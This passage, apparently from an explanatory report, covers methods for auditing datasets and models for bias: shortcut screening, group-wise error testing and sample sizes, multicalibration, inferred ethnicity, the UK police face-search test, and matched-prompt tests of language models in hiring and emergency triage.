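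A shortcut must be both useful for predicting the diagnosis and detectable in the image. Detecting the camera doesn't help a model if the camera is unrelated to the diagnosis, and a model can't use a related camera that leaves no trace in the image. Pavlak and colleagues tested this by adding artificial flaws, such as image compression, to skin images in 36 combinations of flaw and link to cancer. They then trained models and measured how far the AUC fell when the link was reversed. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among flaws with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The method missed four of the 36 combinations, all with very light compression, and these had almost no effect on the models.

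### How much a shortcut could cost

A developer can't easily judge from a utility of 0.05 how badly a model might fail. G-AUDIT therefore includes an optional calibration with a synthetic attribute, such as a watermark in a fixed place in each image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The researchers first add the mark to every malignant image and no benign ones, which gives a utility of 1. They then lower the utility by adding or removing the mark in randomly chosen images.

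At each level of utility, the auditor trains a model and tests it twice. In one test, the mark is linked to cancer as it was in training. In the other, every benign image has the mark and no malignant image does. The difference in AUC between the tests estimates the most AUC a model could lose by relying on a perfectly visible clue of that utility. The auditor then uses the utility of a real attribute, such as the year of the image, to look up the corresponding loss.

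For the skin images that Drenkow and colleagues audited, the worst-case loss in AUC was about 0.2, enough to lower a model's score from 0.9 to 0.7. The loss would usually be smaller in practice, because most real clues are harder to detect and their link to the disease rarely reverses completely.

### What the audits flagged

In HAM10000, a skin-image dataset from two sites, the 2023 method ranked data source as the top possible shortcut, above skin type, rulers and ink marks. The researchers left age, sex and the lesion's location on the body out of the ranking because these factors are medically relevant to cancer.

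G-AUDIT gave a similar result for ISIC 2019, a larger skin dataset with 25,331 training images. The researchers excluded images with missing attributes. The label was malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
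| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width, which probably stand in for the camera or clinic, remained detectable even after the researchers resized all images to the same dimensions. Skin colour had no utility because it was unrelated to the diagnosis in these data. A model could still predict poorly for a skin colour with few images, so an auditor also needs to count the images in each group.

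The doctors' notes contained 5,201 labelled passages, divided among three tasks. For language about whether patients follow advice, and about their appearance or manner, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. For language that questions a patient's credibility, all three attributes had low utility, although sex was more detectable in this task than any attribute was in the other two.

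The third dataset had 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, labeled by whether the patient died. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature, which the table showed as a negative number. Use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. The calibration gave possible AUC losses of up to 0.2 for some attributes. The researchers also compared their detectability scores with an older method, which tests whether a model already trained on the main task encodes the attribute. The rank correlations were between 0.75 and 0.92 across six types of model.

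Drenkow and colleagues conclude that attributes unrelated to the patient are often the most concerning. A clinic's patients, equipment and habits all enter the dataset together, so a trace of the equipment can reveal what kind of patient the clinic treats. In the first version of their paper, they noted that trying to balance a dataset by race or sex can add to the problem. If a team adds a clinic to get more images of dark skin, and that clinic mostly treats advanced cancer, its camera becomes a clue to the diagnosis.

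Technical shortcuts can still disadvantage particular groups. In the doctors' notes, all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could make different errors for these groups without detecting sex or race directly. Three datasets are also too few to show how often equipment matters more than demographics in medical data.

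ICT&health reported in July 2026 that the study had appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. In August, The Jerusalem Post listed the same riskiest attributes as the 2025 preprint: height, width and year for the images, and clinical specialty for the text. The second of the preprint's two versions added two FDA researchers to the author list but did not change the skin-image figures.

### Limits of screening

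An auditor can only screen attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 audit's attributes did not include rulers or ink marks, so it could not have flagged them by name. The HAM10000 audit could flag them because the researchers had additional data that listed them.

Screening one attribute at a time can also miss combinations. If one clinic mostly supplies images of women with cancer and healthy men, and another supplies the reverse, neither sex nor clinic alone predicts the label, but the two together nearly determine it. Gulamali and colleagues (2025) included combined attributes when they tested AEquity, another tool for finding bias in datasets. *Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that AEquity identified known and previously overlooked biases in images, patient records and a national health survey.

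A flag is only a hypothesis about a future model, which may never use the clue. The clue may also be legitimate. For example, ventilator use is a reasonable predictor of death because the sickest patients need ventilators, though it could mislead if hospitals differ in when they use them. The scores are hard to compare between datasets, so there is no universal threshold. Some other detection methods raise false alarms. In *SHORTKIT-ML*'s tests on data with no built-in bias, three of its methods flagged a problem every time.

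Errors in the label can make the calculated utility wrong. In the previous section's invented example, 20% of people in both groups needed care, but the records showed 18% in group A and 12% in group B. Because the true rates are equal, the true utility of group membership is zero. The utility calculated from the faulty records is about 0.005 bits, a tenth of the figure for image year in the skin data, so an auditor would probably rank group membership near the bottom. Yet a model that reproduced these records would miss 40% of the people in group B who need care. A wrong label can also hide a real difference, as cost did when it was used as a measure of illness.

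### After a flag

The team should first ask someone who knows the field whether the attribute has a legitimate link to the outcome. If it doesn't, changing the data is often the safest fix. In the example of two clinics with 500 images each, the team could keep 100 malignant and 100 benign images from each. The clinic attribute would then have zero utility, but the team would lose 600 of its 1,000 images. It could instead collect 300 more benign images from the first clinic and 300 more malignant ones from the second, which might take years if the second clinic sees few cancers.

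The attribute is easy to delete from a table, though other columns may still reveal it. Removing it from an image is harder, as the resized skin photographs showed. The team can crop out rulers or cover ink marks, then repeat the detectability check to see whether any trace remains.

A team can also train a model to find out whether it uses the clue. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes a procedure for models that predict which proteins interact. The researchers first compare a model's performance on its original test set with its performance on an independent dataset. They then change the suspected feature in the data or the model, retrain, and compare the results. For the skin images, a team could train one model on the original photographs and another on copies with the rulers covered, then test both on images from a third clinic. If the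 second model does worse on the original test set but better on the third clinic's images, the first was probably relying on rulers.

*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* cites evidence that removing a shortcut can lower a model's performance for disadvantaged groups. The team therefore has to measure errors separately for each group after removing it.

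## Testing a finished model group by group

Counting a finished model's errors in each group takes only simple arithmetic. The hard part is finding enough people in each group, because a test on a small group can miss a large difference in error rates or show one that isn't there.

### The basic test

The developer starts by choosing the groups to compare, the measure, the threshold (the score above which the model flags someone) and the largest acceptable gap between groups. The measure should suit the system's purpose, since a model usually can't be equal across groups on every measure. These choices are best made before looking at any results, because someone who tries several measures and thresholds will often find a combination that makes the model look fair.

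Suppose an invented test set contains 400 ill people from group A and 100 from group B. The model flags 360 and 85 of them, so recall is 0.90 and 0.85, and the gap is 0.05. The standard error measures how much this gap would vary by chance from one test set to another:

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.039

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, here from −0.03 to 0.13. The results are compatible with a model that treats the groups equally, and also with one that misses 13 more of every 100 ill people in group B than in group A. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but of little use to a hospital. If the largest acceptable gap is 0.05, the whole interval should lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and it does not.

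Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 people in group B. With 4,000 ill people from group A instead of 400, the standard error would fall only from 0.039 to 0.036.

### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. The test above had a power of about 25% for a true gap of 0.05, so it would miss such a gap about three times out of four. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

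A gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured gap to pass this line in 80% of tests, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in all. With n ill people in each group, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 683

Recall depends only on people who have the condition, so the developer needs 683 true cases per group. If the base rate is 5%, that requires 13,660 people from each group. If one group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample must include about 136,600 people to contain that many of its members.

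A random sample this large would also contain over 6,000 cases from the rest of the population. With that many for comparison, about 432 cases from the small group would be enough, provided the small group has the lower recall. The sample could then shrink to about 86,400 people, which is still far more than most test sets contain. Detecting a smaller gap, such as a recall of 0.875 against 0.90, takes about 2,500 cases per group.

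When a condition is rare, comparing false positive rates takes far fewer people than comparing false negative rates, because false positive rates are measured on healthy people. Detecting a rate of 0.15 against 0.10 also takes 683 healthy people per group, but since 95% of the population is healthy, a sample of about 720 people from each group is enough. The same test set may therefore be large enough to show that a model gives one group more false alarms, but far too small to show that it misses more of that group's illnesses.

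### Combined groups and repeated comparisons

A model may work well for women on average but badly for older Asian women, so developers also want to test combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If 5% of the people in a test set of 10,000 are ill, there are 500 ill people, an average of 12 or 13 per combination. If the model finds 11 of 12 ill people in one combination, the 95% confidence interval for its recall in that group runs from about 65% to 99%.

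More groups also mean more false alarms. If a developer compares each of 40 groups with everyone else at the 5% significance level, and the model treats them all equally, about two comparisons will look significant by chance, on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and tests each group at the 0.125% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but raises the number of cases needed per group from 683 to about 1,440. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by 40, and reports that group and every group before it. On average, at most 5% of the reported gaps should be false, under standard conditions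 on how the tests are related.

Either correction makes the developer more likely to miss a real gap, especially in a small group. A missed gap can harm people for years, while a false alarm requires some extra checking. One sensible compromise is to screen with a loose standard and then retest any groups that show a gap on new data.

Developers can summarize a test with a single number, such as the largest gap between any two groups. Ajarra and Basu (2026) use this measure in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, and also consider owners who alter a model's answers to hide the gap. The measure is easy to understand, but chance inflates it when groups are small. If a model's true recall is 0.90 in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 cases, the best and worst results will differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

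Group size and the data used to choose thresholds can change a study's conclusions. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a tool that gives each group its own threshold. In 14 model-dataset pairings with a large initial gap, the tool reduced the gap in nine and failed in five. All five failures reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. One of the datasets was ProPublica's COMPAS file, in which two of the six racial groups have only 31 and 11 people.

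### Searching for the worst-treated group

A developer can have a computer search for the group with the worst results instead of listing every combination. Kearns and colleagues (2017) devised such a search in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. It can find disparities that are hidden when each attribute is tested separately. For example, a model might wrongly flag 18% of healthy men in group A and healthy women in group B, but 2% of healthy women in group A and healthy men in group B. If the four combinations are equally large, the false positive rate is 10% for men, women, group A and group B.

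Kearns and colleagues rate each possible group by its size as well as its gap. For false positives, the score is

share of healthy people who are in the group × |group's false positive rate − overall rate|

To calculate the score, the auditor keeps only healthy people, gives each a 1 if flagged and a 0 if not, and subtracts the overall false positive rate from each value. Suppose the overall rate is 10%, and the model flags 15 of the 50 healthy people in one group. Their values add up to 15 × 0.9 − 35 × 0.1 = 10. If there are 1,000 healthy people in total, the group's score is 10/1,000 = 0.01. This equals the group's share of healthy people (5%) times the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate (30% − 10% = 20 points).

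To run this search, the auditor trains a simple model to predict, from protected attributes alone, which healthy people the original model flags. If the simple model predicts better than chance, its rule describes a group with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that this audit is as hard as the learning-theory problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever one exists. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. Standard learning methods often work in practice, but a badly treated group may still exist even when they find nothing.

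The same idea can guide training. An "auditor" program finds the group with the highest score, a "learner" program retrains the model with a penalty for that group's gap, and the two repeat. The result is a random mixture of the models produced along the way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for making models fairer often equalized results for single attributes but left substantial gaps in groups that combine attributes.

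Weighting by size keeps the search from selecting tiny groups whose results are mostly noise, but it also gives those groups little protection. With a limit of 0.01 and an overall false positive rate of 10%, a model could wrongly flag every healthy person in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and the group's score would be 0.009, still under the limit. The search also picks the most extreme result among many, so the auditor should measure the gap again on people who were not in the search data.

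### Correcting scores within many groups

A score that a doctor reads as a probability can be calibrated for the whole population and still be wrong for particular groups. For example, if 200 people score about 0.30 and 60 of them are ill, the score matches the overall rate. But if those 200 include 50 women over 70, and 20 of these women are ill, their rate is 40%.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be accurate within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so one person can belong to the groups for women, people over 70 and patients of a certain clinic.

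Their algorithm goes through each group and each band of scores, comparing the average score with the share of people who have the condition. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it shifts the scores of everyone in that group and band by the difference. In the example, it would raise the older women's scores from 0.30 to 0.40. Correcting one group's scores can increase the difference in another group, so the algorithm keeps checking until all the differences are within the tolerance.

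The process has to end, because each correction makes the scores more accurate overall. Shifting the scores of a set of people by their average error lowers the overall mean squared error by the square of that shift times the set's share of the population. If the algorithm only corrects sets that contain at least 1% of people and are off by at least 0.1, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. A model that starts with a mean squared error of 0.25, the error from giving every person a score of 0.5, therefore needs at most 2,500 corrections.

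Multicalibration doesn't equalize false positive rates between groups with different base rates. It also fits the scores to the recorded labels, so it would have kept the bias in the care-management algorithm that predicted cost.

### Borrowing data and collecting more

For groups too small to judge alone, statisticians often combine the group's own result with the average for everyone. This is called partial pooling. The group's own result gets the weight

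w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is how much true recall typically varies between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose average recall is 0.90, τ is 0.03, and a group has a measured recall of 0.75. With 20 cases, s² is about 0.0045 and w is one-sixth, so the pooled estimate is 0.875. With 400 cases, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.78.

Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average and produce fewer false alarms. But if the model actually finds only 75% of ill people in a small group, pooling makes that group's result look almost normal. A developer can reduce this problem by using data from similar groups, for example by estimating results for older Asian women from those for older women and for Asian women. This works poorly when the harm occurs only where the groups overlap, as in the fairness gerrymandering example.

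Collecting more data from the small group is the only remedy that adds information about it. Instead of sampling 136,600 people at random, a developer can recruit 13,660 from each of the two groups, or 27,320 in total. If hospitals already know who has the condition, 683 patients with it from each group are enough to compare recall. The recruits should still resemble the people the system will be used on, and those from one group should not all come from a single hospital.

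### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. Many organisations don't record ethnicity, and US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race when people apply for consumer loans other than mortgages.

Analysts there often infer ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that this person belongs to group B is

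0.3 × 4 / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 63%

This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It works less well when groups share many surnames, as Black and white Americans do.

Even accurate probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of the gap between groups. This table of invented figures shows how many healthy people a model wrongly flags in two areas. The analyst can see only the bottom row and the share of each area's residents who belong to group B.

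| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 96 of 800 | 16 of 200 |
| Group A | 14 of 200 | 24 of 800 |
| Everyone | 110 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |

The actual false positive rates are 11.2% for group B and 3.8% for group A, a gap of 7.4 points. One common estimate counts each resident of area 1 as 80% a member of group B and 20% a member of group A. This gives rates of 9.6% and 5.4%, which understates the gap at 4.2 points because it assigns some of group B's false alarms to group A. Another method fits a line through the two areas' false positive rates. The rate rises by 7 points as group B's share of residents rises from 20% to 80%, so extending the line from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 11.7 points. This overstates the gap because part of the rise comes from area 1 having a higher false positive rate for both groups.

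Elzayn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the true gap is guaranteed to lie between these two estimates if two conditions hold. The first estimate is a lower bound if, among people with the same inferred probability, members of group B are flagged more often. The second is an upper bound if, within each group, people with a higher inferred probability are flagged more often. US tax authorities do not record race, so the researchers checked these conditions on taxpayers whose race was known from voter records. The bounds showed that the authorities audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

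Without such conditions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In the table, all 150 false alarms could have been in group B or all in group A, so the gap could be up to 15 points in either direction. An organisation can narrow the range by asking a sample of people for their ethnicity, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

### The test of UK police face search

British police use face-search software to compare a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches that score above a similarity threshold, and a trained operator and an investigating officer then review them. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

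*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes the test. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, divided evenly between women and men of the three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, it left the volunteer's own photo out of the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table shows the share of these searches that produced a false match, except for the last row, which comes from searches in which the volunteer's photo was present.

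| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
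| Correct person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A comparison by ethnicity alone would have given a false match rate of 5.5% for Black people at a threshold of 0.80, hiding the difference between Black women and Black men. The choice of threshold also changes how large the bias looks. At 0.80, Black women's false match rate was roughly a hundred times white women's. At 0.70, it was less than five times white women's, but the difference between the two rates had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57.

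The hundredfold ratio is imprecise. The standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer produced all their false matches. The difference in percentage points is more reliable, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points. That interval is wide because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Each volunteer supplied about ten photos, but photos of the same face tend to produce the same errors, so the laboratory's standard error for Black women was about twice what the same number of unrelated searches would have given.

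The report presents 12 main significance tests, six for false matches and six for correct ones, and the laboratory decided it did not need to adjust for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction, each test would need a p-value of 0.0042 or lower. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would remain significant (both p < 0.001), but the overall difference between women and men would not (p = 0.025).

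At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software found the correct person in only 86.9% of searches for Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% for white and 97.9% for Asian volunteers. Finding no false matches among 60 Black women doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If 5% of Black women would produce a false match, a test of 60 would still have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding none. The police database also has about a hundred times as many photos as the test database, so a search there has many more chances of finding a lookalike.

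False matches mainly affect people whose custody photos are in the database, since they may become suspects. A falsely matched person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photo, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by assuming that searches have the same demographic mix as arrests. On that assumption, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests in its figures.

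Police have not disclosed the threshold they use. The Home Office says the software finds the correct person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It said police had been able to search the database by face since 2013 and had upgraded the system in 2021. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* gives the starting year as 2014, and reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says later versions have much less bias.

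Officials also knew of the laboratory's findings long before the public did. The Home Office received draft results in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

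Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, Wilding and Boffey report. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the order a month later. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

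The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". How reassuring that is depends on how small a gap the test could detect. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the face-search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectorate also found that some investigators did too little further checking before acting on a possible match.

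## Testing language models with matched prompts

A laboratory can test face-search software for the one job it does, but a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many. An employer may use a model to screen applicants while a hospital uses the same one to sort emergency patients. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that fairness depends on context, and that developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every context. They therefore want the organisations that deploy a model to test it in their own setting.

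Those organisations often have no labels to test against, since nobody knows which applicants deserve an interview. Matched-prompt testing doesn't need them. The tester copies a case, changes only a demographic detail such as the applicant's name, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them fictitious applications.

### Calculating the difference

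For each case i, the tester subtracts the output for version B from the output for version A, then averages over all n cases:

estimated gap = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢᴬ − yᵢᴮ)

The output y can be a score, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often run each version several times.

Pairing reduces noise because both versions have the same qualifications or symptoms. The variance of the estimate is

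(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

where σ_A and σ_B measure how much the outputs vary between cases, and ρ is the correlation between the two versions of a case. A strong application usually scores well under either name, so ρ is high and most of the variance cancels out.

When a model makes yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers affect the gap in acceptance rates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. Two unmatched groups of the same size would have given a standard error of 0.46 points if the model accepted half the candidates.

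*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a side test in which the researchers' pairing failed. Applications with Black names were rated 3.01 out of 5 on average, and those with white names 3.43. The researchers then found that their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications. After they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

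### What the method assumes

A matched test uses a name or a single word to represent a whole group. But names can also suggest income, education or nationality, and a model may not link a name to the intended group at all. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled each candidate's group through a name, affiliations and sometimes a language, then asked four models to identify the group. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time. The figure was 48% for Native American versions and 8% for white versions, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that results can also change with the kind of cue.

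The tester also assumes that the detail should make no difference. This is reasonable in hiring but less clearly so in medicine, where some risks vary between groups.

Even when both assumptions hold, a matched test detects only the effect of the detail the tester changed. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost would have passed a matched test on race, because race was not among its inputs.

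### Teams of models in emergency care

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual errors. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. The researchers took 120 real cases from emergency department records and wrote short descriptions of each that differed only in the patient's race, as in "A 47-year-old Black male presents".

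Each team had five agents, all copies of one model. Each agent first independently rated the patient's urgency on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Then, in each of two rounds, the agents read some of the others' answers and revised their own. Finally, the same model combined the five answers into one decision.

The researchers tested five models in four arrangements that differed in whose answers each agent could read. They ran every case three times, giving 360 pairs for each combination. The table shows how many levels more urgent, on average, the final rating was for the Black version than for the white version.

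| Model | Each reads all others | Each reads two neighbours | Each reads the one before | All communicate through one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| MedGemma | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

All 20 gaps favour the same group, but they are small. For Mistral in the first arrangement, the Black version received a more urgent rating in 35 pairs and the white version in 10. The difference of 25 pairs out of 360 gives the 0.069 in the table.

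The agents' first answers already leaned the same way, so discussion didn't create the gap. The gap grew during discussion in some arrangements and shrank in others, with no consistent pattern across models. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the direction of the gap is better established than any ranking of the arrangements. The 20 combinations also share the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate studies would be.

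A smaller test, using only Qwen3, compared men and women on 118 cases. The final decisions showed no difference. During discussion in the last arrangement, however, the gap in scan recommendations shifted in ten cases, each time towards men. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that bias can appear in the agents' discussion without affecting the final decision.

### Attempts to remove the gap

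Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the bias at the final step by telling the model to ignore demographics and, separately, by removing race from the description it received. Neither change moved any of the 20 gaps by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps grew. The earlier agents had already seen the patient's race, so it still affected the final decision through their ratings. Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

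Removing race from the description that every agent reads eliminates the gap, because the two versions become identical. Accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers also gave each agent a different version of the patient. When every agent could read all the others' answers, the gap between the agents that saw the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. Real records are harder to clean than these descriptions, since a name, language or address can still reveal a patient's race after the explicit mention is deleted.

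### Why checking one version misses the difference

One of the 120 patients was a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. In one run, all five agents gave the white version a 3 at every stage. For the Black version, three agents chose 2 and two chose 3, but those two switched to 2 after reading the other answers. A doctor reviewing either record would find a unanimous, medically defensible decision.

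The agents' written reasons would not have helped detect bias. The researchers repeated the first arrangement with two models and had every agent explain its ratings. The final ratings differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 reasons from those runs mentioned race. Chance probably caused some of the 62 differences, because the models' answers vary from run to run, but the reasons gave no way to tell which.

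Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the gap either. The researchers could compare the models' ratings with a recorded triage level for 60 cases, and the average error differed between the Black and white versions by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. A hospital that only reviews its past decisions has a similar problem, because it has just one version of each patient. It has to rerun the whole system with the detail changed to find the difference.

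### Whether a more urgent rating is a harm

Wang and colleagues consider the gap a harm, although it could look like a benefit to Black patients because a more urgent rating usually means seeing a doctor sooner. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward can delay another, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry their own risks. However, the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the recorded level, so a more urgent rating sometimes corrected an error. Four of the five models were slightly more accurate on the versions with Black patients.

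A different rating could also be justified if Black patients with the same recorded symptoms were in more danger. For example, a normal pulse oximeter reading deserves more caution in a patient with darker skin. But such risks probably don't explain the models' ratings. The models also gave more urgent ratings to Hispanic versions in 19 of the 20 combinations and to Asian versions in 18, which looks more like a general response to a minority label than a response to a specific risk. Eight of the written reasons from Mistral's agents cited race as a risk factor, but none of these came from a run where the final ratings differed.

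The matched test can't show whether Black patients fare worse than white patients with the same symptoms and urgency, because both versions of the prompt describe one real patient with one outcome. Researchers would have to follow real patients and compare their outcomes.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

The result of a matched test also depends on the text around the case. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changing the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

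The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking these three for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for that last test. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

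The bias persisted at a similar size after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's careers page text, even though that language had seemed a likely cause. The bias also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Selectivity may partly explain the result. The four open models in the study accepted 86% to 95% of candidates under the simple prompt, so few candidates were close to the cut-off, where a small preference could change the decision. When the prompt included realistic detail, Mistral Small accepted only 40%. An employer who plans to interview one applicant in ten should therefore test the model at that acceptance rate.

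As in the emergency cases, the bias did not show in the explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such unstated biases in hiring, lending and university admissions.

Removing names may not be enough, because models also favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models internally. They found one direction in a model's activity that separated Black from white candidates and another that separated men from women, then moved the model's representation of every candidate to the midpoint of each. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

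### Results from 2026

Studies from 2026 disagree on whether language models are biased in hiring, and in which direction. In Gao and colleagues' tests, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates, and a single model is weak evidence about its whole generation. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also found that models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women and Black candidates more often.

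Keita and colleagues found the opposite gap for pay, in favour of men. They asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The male and female versions also contained different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the researchers separated the effects, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

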